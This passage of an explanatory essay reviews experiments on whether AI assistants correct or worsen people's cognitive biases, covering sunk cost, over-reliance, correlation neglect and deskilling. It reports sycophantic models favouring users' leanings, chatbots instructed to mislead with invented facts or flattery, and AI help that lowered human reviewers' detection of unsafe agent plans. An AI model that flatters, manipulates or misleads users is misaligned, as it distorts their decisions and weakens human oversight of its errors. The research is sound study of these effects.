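Hussein Keke and colleagues attribute the difference to conflict. In their account, people who have committed to an answer notice when ChatGPT disagrees and then think harder. That may be right, but people who answered first also used about twice as many of the ready-made questions to ChatGPT (1.33 each, compared with 0.63). ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so asking more often would have raised scores even if nobody thought harder.

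BIT's reflective group did differ clearly from the others on a moral dilemma. People judged whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether it is acceptable to stop the train by pushing a man off a bridge, which also kills one to save five. Without an assistant, approval was about 71 points higher for diverting the train than for pushing the man. In the reflective group, the difference was 56 points. BIT suggests that Pip made people consider what the two cases have in common, and so judge them more consistently.

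That interpretation is doubtful. BIT's regression has one answer per participant and sorts people by which dilemma they saw first, which suggests that it compares the first answers of different people. If so, they gave those answers before seeing the second dilemma and couldn't have been comparing the two. It is also unclear whether the change was an improvement. BIT's estimates imply that approval of pushing the man rose from about 14 to 27 per cent. BIT points out that Kantian ethics treats the cases differently, because pushing the man uses him as a means. Someone who approves of one act and not the other may therefore be applying a principle rather than showing a bias.

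### Could drop-out explain the results?

Talking to Pip took time, and many people gave up. The median time to finish was about six minutes without an assistant and almost ten minutes in the required and reflective groups.

| Group | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1,301 | 94% |
| Optional | 1,285 | 83% |
| Required | 1,301 | 70% |
| Reflective | 1,221 | 65% |

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they stop being comparable if different kinds of people leave each one. Those who finished were younger than those who left, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income. Impatient people may be more prone to these biases and quicker to quit. In that case, the required group would look less biased even if Pip had no effect.

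BIT calculated what would happen under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, and found that some of its results could shrink substantially or even reverse. A rough calculation shows how extreme those assumptions have to be. Out of every 100 people who started, 94 finished without an assistant and 70 finished in the required group, so an extra 24 left. Suppose that Pip had no effect and that their departure alone reduced the sunk cost gap from 29 to 16 points. Their own gap would then have to be

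(94 × 29 − 70 × 16) / 24 ≈ 67 points

This is about four times the gap among the people who stayed. For outcome bias, the same calculation gives 96 points, so nearly everyone who left would have been swayed by the missed flight. Such selective drop-out seems unlikely, so drop-out may account for part of the improvement but probably not most of it.

BIT also analysed everyone who answered each question, including people who quit later and the fastest 5 per cent, whom it had removed from the main results. In this analysis, the sunk cost gap fell from 27 points without an assistant to 14 in the required group, a similar reduction to the main results. Some people left before they reached the hotel question, so this check only partly addresses the problem.

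The report also contains a smaller error. BIT gives the size of the optional group as 1,081 after removing the fastest people, but only 1,072 had finished. Two digits seem to have been swapped, because the four groups add up to 3,793 if the number is 1,018.

All these results come from imagined choices, with no actual deposits or flights at stake. BIT warns that people may not do in real life what they say they would do in a survey.

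### Doctors with a second opinion

Medical trials use more realistic problems and participants who know the subject, but most measure whether the answer is right, not whether a particular bias has shrunk. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult written cases. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 had the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for those who worked alone.

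GPT-5 by itself scored 77.1 per cent, much higher than the doctors it assisted. These doctors gave 178 answers that were wrong at first when GPT-5 was right, and they corrected only 85 of them. Good advice therefore often fails because people don't take it. The assisted doctors had also been right only 25.4 per cent of the time before they saw any suggestion, well below the doctors who worked alone. They may have tried less hard because they expected help. A before-and-after comparison would show a 32-point improvement from using GPT-5, while the comparison between groups shows 20.

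An assistant can also pick up the bias it should correct. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested 70 clinicians with a customised GPT-4 that produced its own diagnosis and then compared it with the clinician's. Average scores were 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when clinicians answered before seeing the model's analysis, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The two AI groups did not differ significantly.

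Everett and colleagues then checked 58 cases for overlap. When the clinician had gone first, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the model had gone first. The model seems to have anchored on what the clinician had written. A doctor who settles too early on the wrong disease might therefore ask the model for a second opinion and get the same wrong diagnosis.

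*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a bias the way BIT does. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain. The script was the same, but the patient was a white man for half the physicians and a Black woman for the rest. The physicians answered four questions, saw or requested advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers.

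| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |
| Gap | 16 points | 15 points |

The advice improved accuracy by about 18 points for both patients but left the gap between them almost unchanged, so advice can improve decisions without making them less biased. The gap may not reflect a stable bias, since an earlier study with the same videos found physicians biased in a different way. With 25 physicians in each group, the result could also reflect which physicians happened to see which patient.

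Some advice does not improve accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) covers a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model with European clearance for medical diagnosis. Doctors who used it spent less time on each case but were no more accurate.

The results also depend on how researchers present the advice. *Experimenting with GenAI*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares fixed screenshots of AI advice with live conversation and finds that screenshots can overstate the effect of the advice. Bentegeac and colleagues used fixed suggestions, as did Goh and colleagues for two of their four questions, so a live chat might have helped their participants less.

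### Money, forecasts and stereotypes

In finance, researchers can set up choices with a provably right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two providers of the same index fund. Each provider takes a fixed commission from every deposit and a percentage of the fund at the end:

final value = (deposit − commission) × (1 − percentage fee) × market growth

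Market growth is the same for both providers, so neither the market's performance nor the investor's appetite for risk can change which is better. Suppose one charges £1 per deposit and 3 per cent at the end, and the other charges £2 and 1 per cent. For deposits of £100, the second is better, because the first leaves 99 × 0.97 = £96.03 before growth and the second leaves 98 × 0.99 = £97.02. For deposits of £20, the first is better, so the choice is hard to judge without calculating.

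In a trial with 3,700 participants, a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when instructed to promote that provider, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse one (University of Bayreuth, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions*, 2026). The chatbot influenced people about as strongly in either direction, so the improvement under good advice does not show that they had learned to compare fees.

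Advice can also be useful when the assistant flatters the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people in the US a selection from 30 tasks, such as forecasting a company's earnings, updating a probability after new evidence, and dividing money between savings and a stock fund. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for a few minutes before deciding.

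The models were sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the conversation brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed the sycophancy. When they told the models to be more sycophantic, people no longer moved closer together, but they didn't move further apart than people who had no chat.

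Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent wrongly predicted that the conversations would push people further towards their initial leaning. The conversations moved people away from it instead, but that shift did not necessarily correct a bias. In tasks that depend on taste, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger, a person's first inclination may have been right for them.

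Advice against a bias can also go too far. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports an experiment in which people chose personality traits for men and women with the help of character descriptions from ChatGPT. Descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes strengthened people's bias, while those that challenged the stereotypes reversed it. A recruiter whose assistant challenges stereotypes might switch from favouring men for a job to favouring women, when the aim was to judge both by the same standard.

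### Arguing against a false belief

A related kind of correction targets a person's beliefs instead of their reasoning. The best-known experiment appears in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024). More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

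Later experiments have applied the method to other subjects. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. Its instructions were to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold, using whatever arguments and tone worked best, but without inventing evidence. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. An accurate argument may therefore fail because of what the listener thinks of its source.

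Correcting a stated false belief is easier for a machine than removing a bias. In an argument about the moon landing, the assistant needs to know the facts, and the person has already said what they believe. It doesn't have to work out from a few remarks whether a choice reflects a hidden bias or an unusual preference.

Persuading someone to give up a false belief may not correct the bias that produced it. Someone who reads only what supports their views may give up one false belief after a good argument and form another in the same way next week. Costello and colleagues also found that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell slightly, so something more general may have changed. But people may have become warier of conspiracy theories in general while still treating evidence on other subjects as they did before.

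By this distinction, the anchoring result in BIT's required group looks more like a corrected belief. People probably learned how many babies are born each day in the US. A question about births in France would have shown whether they had also learned to ignore random numbers.

### Better answers, better reasoning and lasting skill

If the volunteer moves the meeting to the library after talking to an assistant, the advice may have had any of three effects. It may have improved only the answer, because the volunteer did as the assistant said. It may also have improved the volunteer's reasoning, so that they now see that the £300 is gone either way. Or it may have taught the volunteer a lasting skill, which they will use in a different decision without an assistant.

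Most of the trials measure only people's answers. One way to test their reasoning would be to change a fact after the conversation and see whether they adjust. If the volunteer learned that the library's roof leaked, they would go back to the hotel if they had understood the advice rather than just memorised "choose the library". Asking people how sure they are is a poor substitute. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the AI made people more confident in their decisions, but people can become more confident without understanding the problem any better.

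After the main scenarios, BIT tested whether participants had learned a skill by giving everyone two new problems to solve without Pip. One was about gym memberships, with a decoy for half the participants. In the other, a person reads terrible reviews of a film and either has already bought a non-refundable £15 ticket or hasn't bought one yet. BIT found no significant difference between the groups on either problem. People who had just been told by Pip that money already spent should not matter were about as affected by the cinema ticket as people who had never talked to it.

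The cinema problem is an imperfect test of this. A ticket holder can see the film for free, while anyone else has to pay £15, so even a person with no sunk cost bias has more reason to go if they have a ticket. That part of the gap would remain however well Pip taught the lesson. BIT's test could also have missed a small benefit, especially because so many people dropped out.

Bad advice didn't seem to carry over to the gym problem either. Pip had strengthened the decoy effect in the magazine scenario, but the people it had advised were no more susceptible to the gym decoy than anyone else. One short conversation about each bias, with no practice, may be too little to change a habit, for better or worse. The trial can't show how months of regular use would affect people's unaided judgement.

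## When the assistant is wrong and people follow it

An assistant meant to correct biases can also strengthen them, as Pip did with the magazine decoy. It can also have its own biases, because it learned from text that people wrote. The harm its biases do depends on whether people notice them. In several experiments from 2026, researchers deliberately made the assistant wrong to test whether people would notice.

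### Biases in the corrector

Researchers test language models for bias with the kinds of problems that psychologists give to people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran many of these experiments on leading families of models. Large, advanced models often gave rational answers to belief tasks, which ask for an estimate that can be right or wrong, such as a probability. On preference tasks, which ask for a choice, such as between a sure sum and a gamble, the answers became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced.

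A human-like preference isn't necessarily an error, but it is a drawback in an assistant meant to correct people's biases. The volunteer has to choose, not estimate, so newer models' progress on probability problems doesn't show that they are less likely to favour the room that has already cost £300.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on 220 scenarios covering eight biases, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. They varied the details and the amount of context, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. On average, between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of answers were consistent with a bias. Larger models tended to be less biased. Extra context usually reduced bias too, but it increased overattribution by up to 8.8 per cent. Overattribution is the habit of attributing someone's behaviour to their character when the situation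 may explain it.

The newest models in that test were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, so the percentages are out of date. Some of the answers counted as biased also look sensible. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are shown, one in overalls and boots and the other in a shirt and dress trousers, and the model has to guess who is the therapist. Electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so Bayes' rule supports choosing the person in the shirt. Knipper and colleagues count that guess as biased because each person is equally likely to be the therapist, which is true only before anyone sees the clothes. In another example, the answer counted as biased is to take a guaranteed 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average, which many people would do after careful thought. Both examples come from categories with relatively high rates of bias.

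Telling a model to avoid bias can help, but not with every bias. Bini and colleagues found that asking models to decide rationally reduced their biases. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that the effect depends on the bias. The three models they tested, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, chose the first option in a list about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. Debiasing instructions greatly reduced this tendency, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4 per cent on judgement problems, which included anchoring and sunk cost.

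This may be because a model loses no useful information by ignoring the order of a list, whereas a general warning about a mental shortcut may lead it to discount information that matters. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so their results may not conflict. But a developer can't assume that a line in the system prompt will make an assistant fit to correct sunk cost errors. Huang and colleagues had more success when they altered the models' internal activations, which cut biased responses by 26 to 32 per cent. However, altering Qwen's activations to reduce judgement biases lowered its scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points.

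### When the assistant takes the user's side

A biased assistant could still be a useful check if its mistakes were unrelated to the user's, but sycophancy makes them coincide. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if people rate agreement highly, the training rewards agreement. Huang and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to this training. A volunteer who writes "it would be a waste not to use the hotel now, wouldn't it?" has shown which answer would get a good rating.

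Conlon and Schwardmann's models fit this account because their advice mostly supported the user's first leaning. That advice still improved average accuracy, so a sycophantic assistant can be useful, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the user is right.

Agreement from a sycophantic assistant is weaker evidence that a judgement is correct than agreement from a frank one, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a frank assistant agrees with 80 per cent of its user's correct judgements and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones. A user who is 70 per cent sure of a judgement should become 90 per cent sure when the assistant agrees, because agreement is four times as likely if the judgement is correct. If a sycophantic assistant agrees with 95 per cent of the correct judgements and 85 per cent of the mistaken ones, its agreement should raise the same user's confidence only from 70 to 72 per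 cent. A user who can't tell which kind of assistant is agreeing may become far too confident.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn from experience which assistants to distrust. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest.

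Students did learn when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Across the experiments, people with this feedback followed a helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, people followed the helpful assistant 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Most questions people bring to an assistant come without an answer key, so the result without feedback is probably closer to ordinary use.

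Even with feedback, people remained vulnerable when they were unsure. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the student had little confidence. Students who had just seen the assistant get four answers wrong still adopted its answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance. They knew that it was often wrong, but on average they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

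Of the tactics used in the conversations, flattery was the most strongly associated with success, but the model may have flattered people more once they were already giving way. Unlike ordinary assistants, these were also instructed to persuade. The experiments therefore show how far fluent, persistent argument can lead people, but not how often an assistant's everyday errors mislead them.

### The tempting answer with an explanation attached

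*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments in which people worked on seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. The assistant, GPT-4o, gave an answer with a short explanation. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others, in random order. Because the faulty version gives the tempting answer, it is a good model of a corrector that has the same bias as its user.

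| First experiment (359 people) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available, gives the correct answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant available, gives the tempting wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent when it was wrong. Access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably when they received more wrong answers.

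Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person continues to reason about the result. They propose that AI acts as a "System 3" outside the brain, adding to the division of thought into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2".

The figure of 80 per cent overstates how much people surrendered. More than half the answers were wrong without any assistant, presumably often because people fell for the tempting answer by themselves. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents, and then reads the same answer from the assistant, has followed it without giving up a better judgement. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a measure of over-reliance rather than agreement. It means that roughly three in ten of the answers people would have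 got right by themselves became wrong when a faulty answer was available. That is still a large effect, given that people ignored the assistant on nearly half of the puzzles.

In a third experiment, some people earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the faulty answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and scored 45.5 per cent on the puzzles with faulty advice, compared with 30.7 per cent. But money and feedback also raised scores without the assistant, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. The gap between working alone and working with a faulty assistant therefore remained, at about 12 points in the control group and 19 points among those with money and feedback.

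People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the faulty answers. In the first experiment, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. It is reasonable to trust an assistant that is usually right, but people extended the same trust to its wrong answers, and neither the wording nor the confidence of those answers showed that they were wrong.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

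The puzzles didn't let people say "I don't know", an option that matters in real decisions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Such details rarely appear in text, so a model trained on text tends to make them up.

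| Experiment, with no money at stake | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: people could ask a live AI | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: people could see a recorded AI answer | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, and people rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: as 1b | 32% | 2% |
| 4: the AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |

With no money at stake in experiments 2 to 4, people were correct 27.5 per cent of the time without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. The AI had therefore replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as filling gaps where people would have said nothing. Only the second experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

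People were more careful when money was at stake. In the paid versions, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. People with the AI consulted it less often and gave more correct answers under these incentives than without them. But in the third experiment they still declined only 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 per cent among people with the same incentives and no AI. On those averages, a person would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

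Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That argument is too strong, because participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail, and someone who has found chatbots reliable about films has a reason to accept their answers. Some stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the same trust in a different AI might have improved accuracy. The experiments are better evidence about whether people choose to answer at all or say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses as much.

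The result is a particular problem for an assistant meant to correct biases, because overconfidence is one of the biases it should reduce. Often the best correction is to say that nobody can know yet. The volunteer may have no way to find out whether the library's new room will be ready in time. A fluent guess from the assistant could make the volunteer feel certain when doubt was justified, even if the guess contained no error of logic.

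### Learning the machine's mistakes

When an AI makes systematic errors, people can learn a mistaken rule from them, so the harm isn't limited to a single decision. The psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute study this with an invented disease. Participants decide whether a patient has it by judging whether a picture of tissue has more dark or light cells. The task is easy enough that people do well alone. An AI then advises them, and its errors all go the same way: it either misses sick patients or labels healthy ones as sick.

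In experiments from 2023, people followed the AI into mistakes they would have avoided alone, and they kept making the same kind of mistake after the AI was gone. These experiments are clearer evidence of over-reliance than the film questions, because participants could see the correct answer on the screen.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, repeated the procedure in three new experiments, in which people judged 60 pictures with the AI and then 25 without it. They mainly tested warnings, which reduced the transfer of bias. The third experiment added a group that never had an AI. Even people who had been warned made more errors with the AI's help than this group made alone. Whether the AI missed sick patients or raised false alarms made no significant difference.

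The pictures and the disease were fictional, so participants had no habits or expertise to protect them. Professionals may also be susceptible. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers believed the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and adopted them.

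Bias can also pass from people to a model and back, because models learn from people. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied these feedback loops with tasks such as judging whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. People were slightly biased towards answering "sad", an algorithm trained on their judgements was more biased, and people who then worked with the algorithm became more likely to answer "sad" themselves.

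A model can enlarge a bias without any new cause. Suppose people label a set of ambiguous scans "sick" 55 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the most likely label will call every one of them "sick". If its users move even a quarter of the way towards the model's answers, they will say "sick" about 66 per cent of the time, and the next model may learn from those labels. A slight initial bias is enough to start this process if the model's errors are more consistent than people's.

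Everyday decisions are more varied than 60 verdicts on nearly identical pictures. But if an assistant consistently leans one way, for example towards keeping existing bookings, that lean will affect the advice a regular user gets on many different decisions, as well as the advice given to everyone else who uses the same model. Human advisers have biases too, but a person who asks several friends will usually get advice with different biases.

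### Fewer catches with help than without

People who check an AI's work are useful mainly when they correctly disagree with it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study, mainly from Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. A committee of three people judged each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

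Without help, the committees answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3 per cent correctly. They often failed on different questions, so someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78 per cent.

Other committees had one of two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

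| Questions that the model got wrong | Committees right without help | Committees right with help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini, smaller tasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Help from a model raised committees' accuracy on the questions that model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. With Sonnet's help, committees gave about 190 more correct answers where the model was right and about 220 fewer where it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's help and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's, so measuring only the total would have missed these effects. Without help, committees recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

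Showing several options did not solve the problem. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, people rarely chose the right one, even though they couldn't see the ranking. On a set of questions about deception, only 11 per cent of those who chose a listed answer chose the correct one. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts of the work to people, but on one set of factual questions it filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

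Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and do not claim that the assistance caused the difference. They also identified the models' errors from a separate run of each model, which could search the web on some questions where the assistants could not. The advice a person saw may therefore have differed from the answer in the table. Still, the drop was similar across both methods and both models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one design.

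### Counting the same evidence twice

Some errors arise even when the assistant states the evidence correctly. Suppose the volunteer has no idea whether the library's room will be ready, then reads a local news report that justifies a probability of 70 per cent. The volunteer asks an assistant, which finds the same report and gives the same probability. The assistant has added no new evidence, so the volunteer should stay at 70 per cent.

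It is easy to treat the second opinion as independent confirmation. The first reading moved the odds from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3. Counting it again multiplies the odds by 7/3 a second time:

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or a probability of 49/58 ≈ 84 per cent

If the assistant had drawn on a separate and equally good source, 84 per cent would have been correct. The mistake is failing to ask where the second opinion came from. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Amine Bennouna, who helped develop a mathematical model of it at MIT, compared the effect to an echo chamber, Infobae reported.

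Double counting can also reverse a decision. If one clue favours the library by 3 to 1 and another favours the hotel by 4 to 1, together they favour the hotel by 4 to 3. But if the assistant knows only the first clue and repeats it, a volunteer who counts that clue twice will favour the library by 9 to 4, even though the assistant was right about the clue.

The MIT model appears in its current form in Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. It covers decisions with two possible answers, and it has four main quantities:

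- τ_H and τ_A measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence is.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- β is trust, the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value.

For a person who ignores the overlap completely, the chance of a correct decision is

Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) )

where Φ converts the ratio of signal to noise into a probability, using the normal distribution. The last term under the root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice. It adds noise and no signal, and it disappears when λ is zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier model from 2026, gives the same result for numerical estimates: ignoring the overlap costs nothing if there isn't any.

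A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the AI than without it. Someone who ignores the overlap can do worse if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI is weak. At full trust, the first condition means the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. If the overlap is 90 per cent, the AI's evidence must be at least 80 per cent as informative as the person's for the AI to help. Below that level, a somewhat better AI can do more harm, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice.

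However, the loss of accuracy is small. By the formula, at full trust and 90 per cent overlap, the most harmful AI would reduce the accuracy of someone who is right 76 per cent of the time alone to about 75 per cent. With total overlap, nobody loses more than about 1.4 percentage points unless they trust the AI's evidence more than their own. Correlation neglect distorts confidence much more, as the jump from 70 to 84 per cent shows. This distortion matters when people use their confidence to decide how much to stake or whether to look for more information.

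The evidence on how badly people neglect the overlap between an AI's evidence and their own is mixed. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that people fail to account for it. Kong and colleagues tested their model on 2,199 answers from an earlier experiment, in which people answered questions on mathematics, physics and morality before and after seeing an AI's response. They could rule out total neglect, but the overlap was too low for them to measure partial neglect precisely. On average, people already had about 7 per cent of the evidence from GPT-4o and 13 per cent of the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

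The overlap is probably far higher when someone asks for advice about their own life. Almost everything the assistant knows about the volunteer's two rooms comes from the volunteer. Its general knowledge about sunk costs may be new to the volunteer, but if it says that the hotel "sounds like the safer option", it may only be restating the volunteer's description. A sycophantic assistant makes this worse by repeating the parts the volunteer wants to hear.

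### When help is worth having

A wrong assistant does harm and a right one does good, so the balance depends on how often it is right and how people respond. Shaw and Nave's first experiment allows a rough estimate. If the assistant gives the correct answer on a share p of the puzzles, people's average accuracy should be

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

When p is about 0.36, this equals the 45.8 per cent that people scored alone. An assistant that was right on only 40 per cent of these puzzles, less often than the people it advised, would still have helped slightly, because people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones and solved many puzzles without asking.

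This estimate is limited because it assumes that people would respond in the same way to a better or worse assistant, and that every mistake does equal harm. The second assumption fails if, for example, a doctor saves a minute by following ten correct suggestions but harms a patient by following one wrong one. The average also doesn't show which errors remain. If an assistant is right in 95 per cent of cases but fails where its users share its bias, it will raise their average accuracy and still be nearly useless for correcting that bias.

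Whether AI appears to help also depends on the comparison. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a large review of earlier experiments found that people and AI together often made worse decisions than the better of the two alone. People can fall short of that standard and still do better than they would without AI. In the data that Kong and colleagues analysed, people's scores rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent with AI. Those who had GPT-4o reached 85.1 per cent, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4. They got some questions wrong by overruling it.

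This suggests the opposite error, giving advice too little weight. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The doctors in the nephrology trial also often passed over GPT-5's correct suggestions. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, although averaging the two views would be more accurate.

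Under-use also offers some protection against double counting. At the level of trust that Kong and colleagues measured, even a person who ignored overlap completely would suffer from double counting only if the overlap exceeded about 86 per cent. Telling people simply to trust AI more would remove that margin, and the gain would depend on the AI. When Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, the person's or the AI's, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with GPT-4o and fell by 1.4 points with Llama.

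They attribute the second result to the rule's limited information. It used only the person's stated confidence and the AI's typical accuracy on each question, while people could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. The estimate of under-use also reflects less badly on participants than it seems to, because they had less information than the researchers. Kong and colleagues worked out how strong the AI's evidence was by running each model up to 50 times per question, but participants saw only one response and could not know whether the others would have agreed.

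People can therefore trust AI too little on average and still make serious mistakes by following it. If they trusted it more in general, they would accept more of both its good and its bad advice, and if they trusted it less, they would accept less of both. To accept more good advice and less bad advice, they have to recognise which answers are wrong, which requires either feedback or enough knowledge of the subject to judge the answers themselves.

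## What people can still do when the assistant is taken away

Recognising a wrong answer takes skill, and people keep up a skill by using it. If an assistant does the reasoning, its users may become worse at reasoning alone, and so worse at telling when the assistant is wrong. In experiments, people who use AI for a short session often do worse once it is taken away than people who never had it. The evidence about months of use is conflicting, and very little of it concerns people's ability to notice their own biases.

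### How help can weaken a skill

To decide alone whether to keep the £300 hotel room, the volunteer has to notice that the payment is influencing them, remember that they can't get it back, and compare the rooms without considering it. Each step is practice for similar decisions. If an assistant supplies the answer, the volunteer may make the same choice without any of the practice. Over time, this offloading may lead to deskilling, leaving the volunteer less able to make such decisions alone.

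Easy help may also make people give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two reasons. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect every task to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than before. They also miss the chance to learn what they can do unaided, which they need to know when deciding whether a problem is worth another try. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper's experiments measured only whether people gave up and did not test why.

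A poor result without the assistant can have different causes:

| Outcome | What it would mean for the volunteer | How it would show up in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | They used to see that the £300 was gone, and no longer can | They do worse than they once did, even when they try hard |
| Never acquiring a skill | They have never had to work out a sunk cost | They improve less than similar people who practised alone |
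| Keeping a skill but not using it | They could work it out, but don't bother | They do well again once they have a reason to try |

People may perform poorly without the assistant because they have stopped using a skill or because they never learned it. Most studies measure only performance, so the cause is often unclear. The cause matters because people who have stopped using a skill may need only a reason to use it, while those who never learned it need teaching.

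### Fractions, reading and logic puzzles

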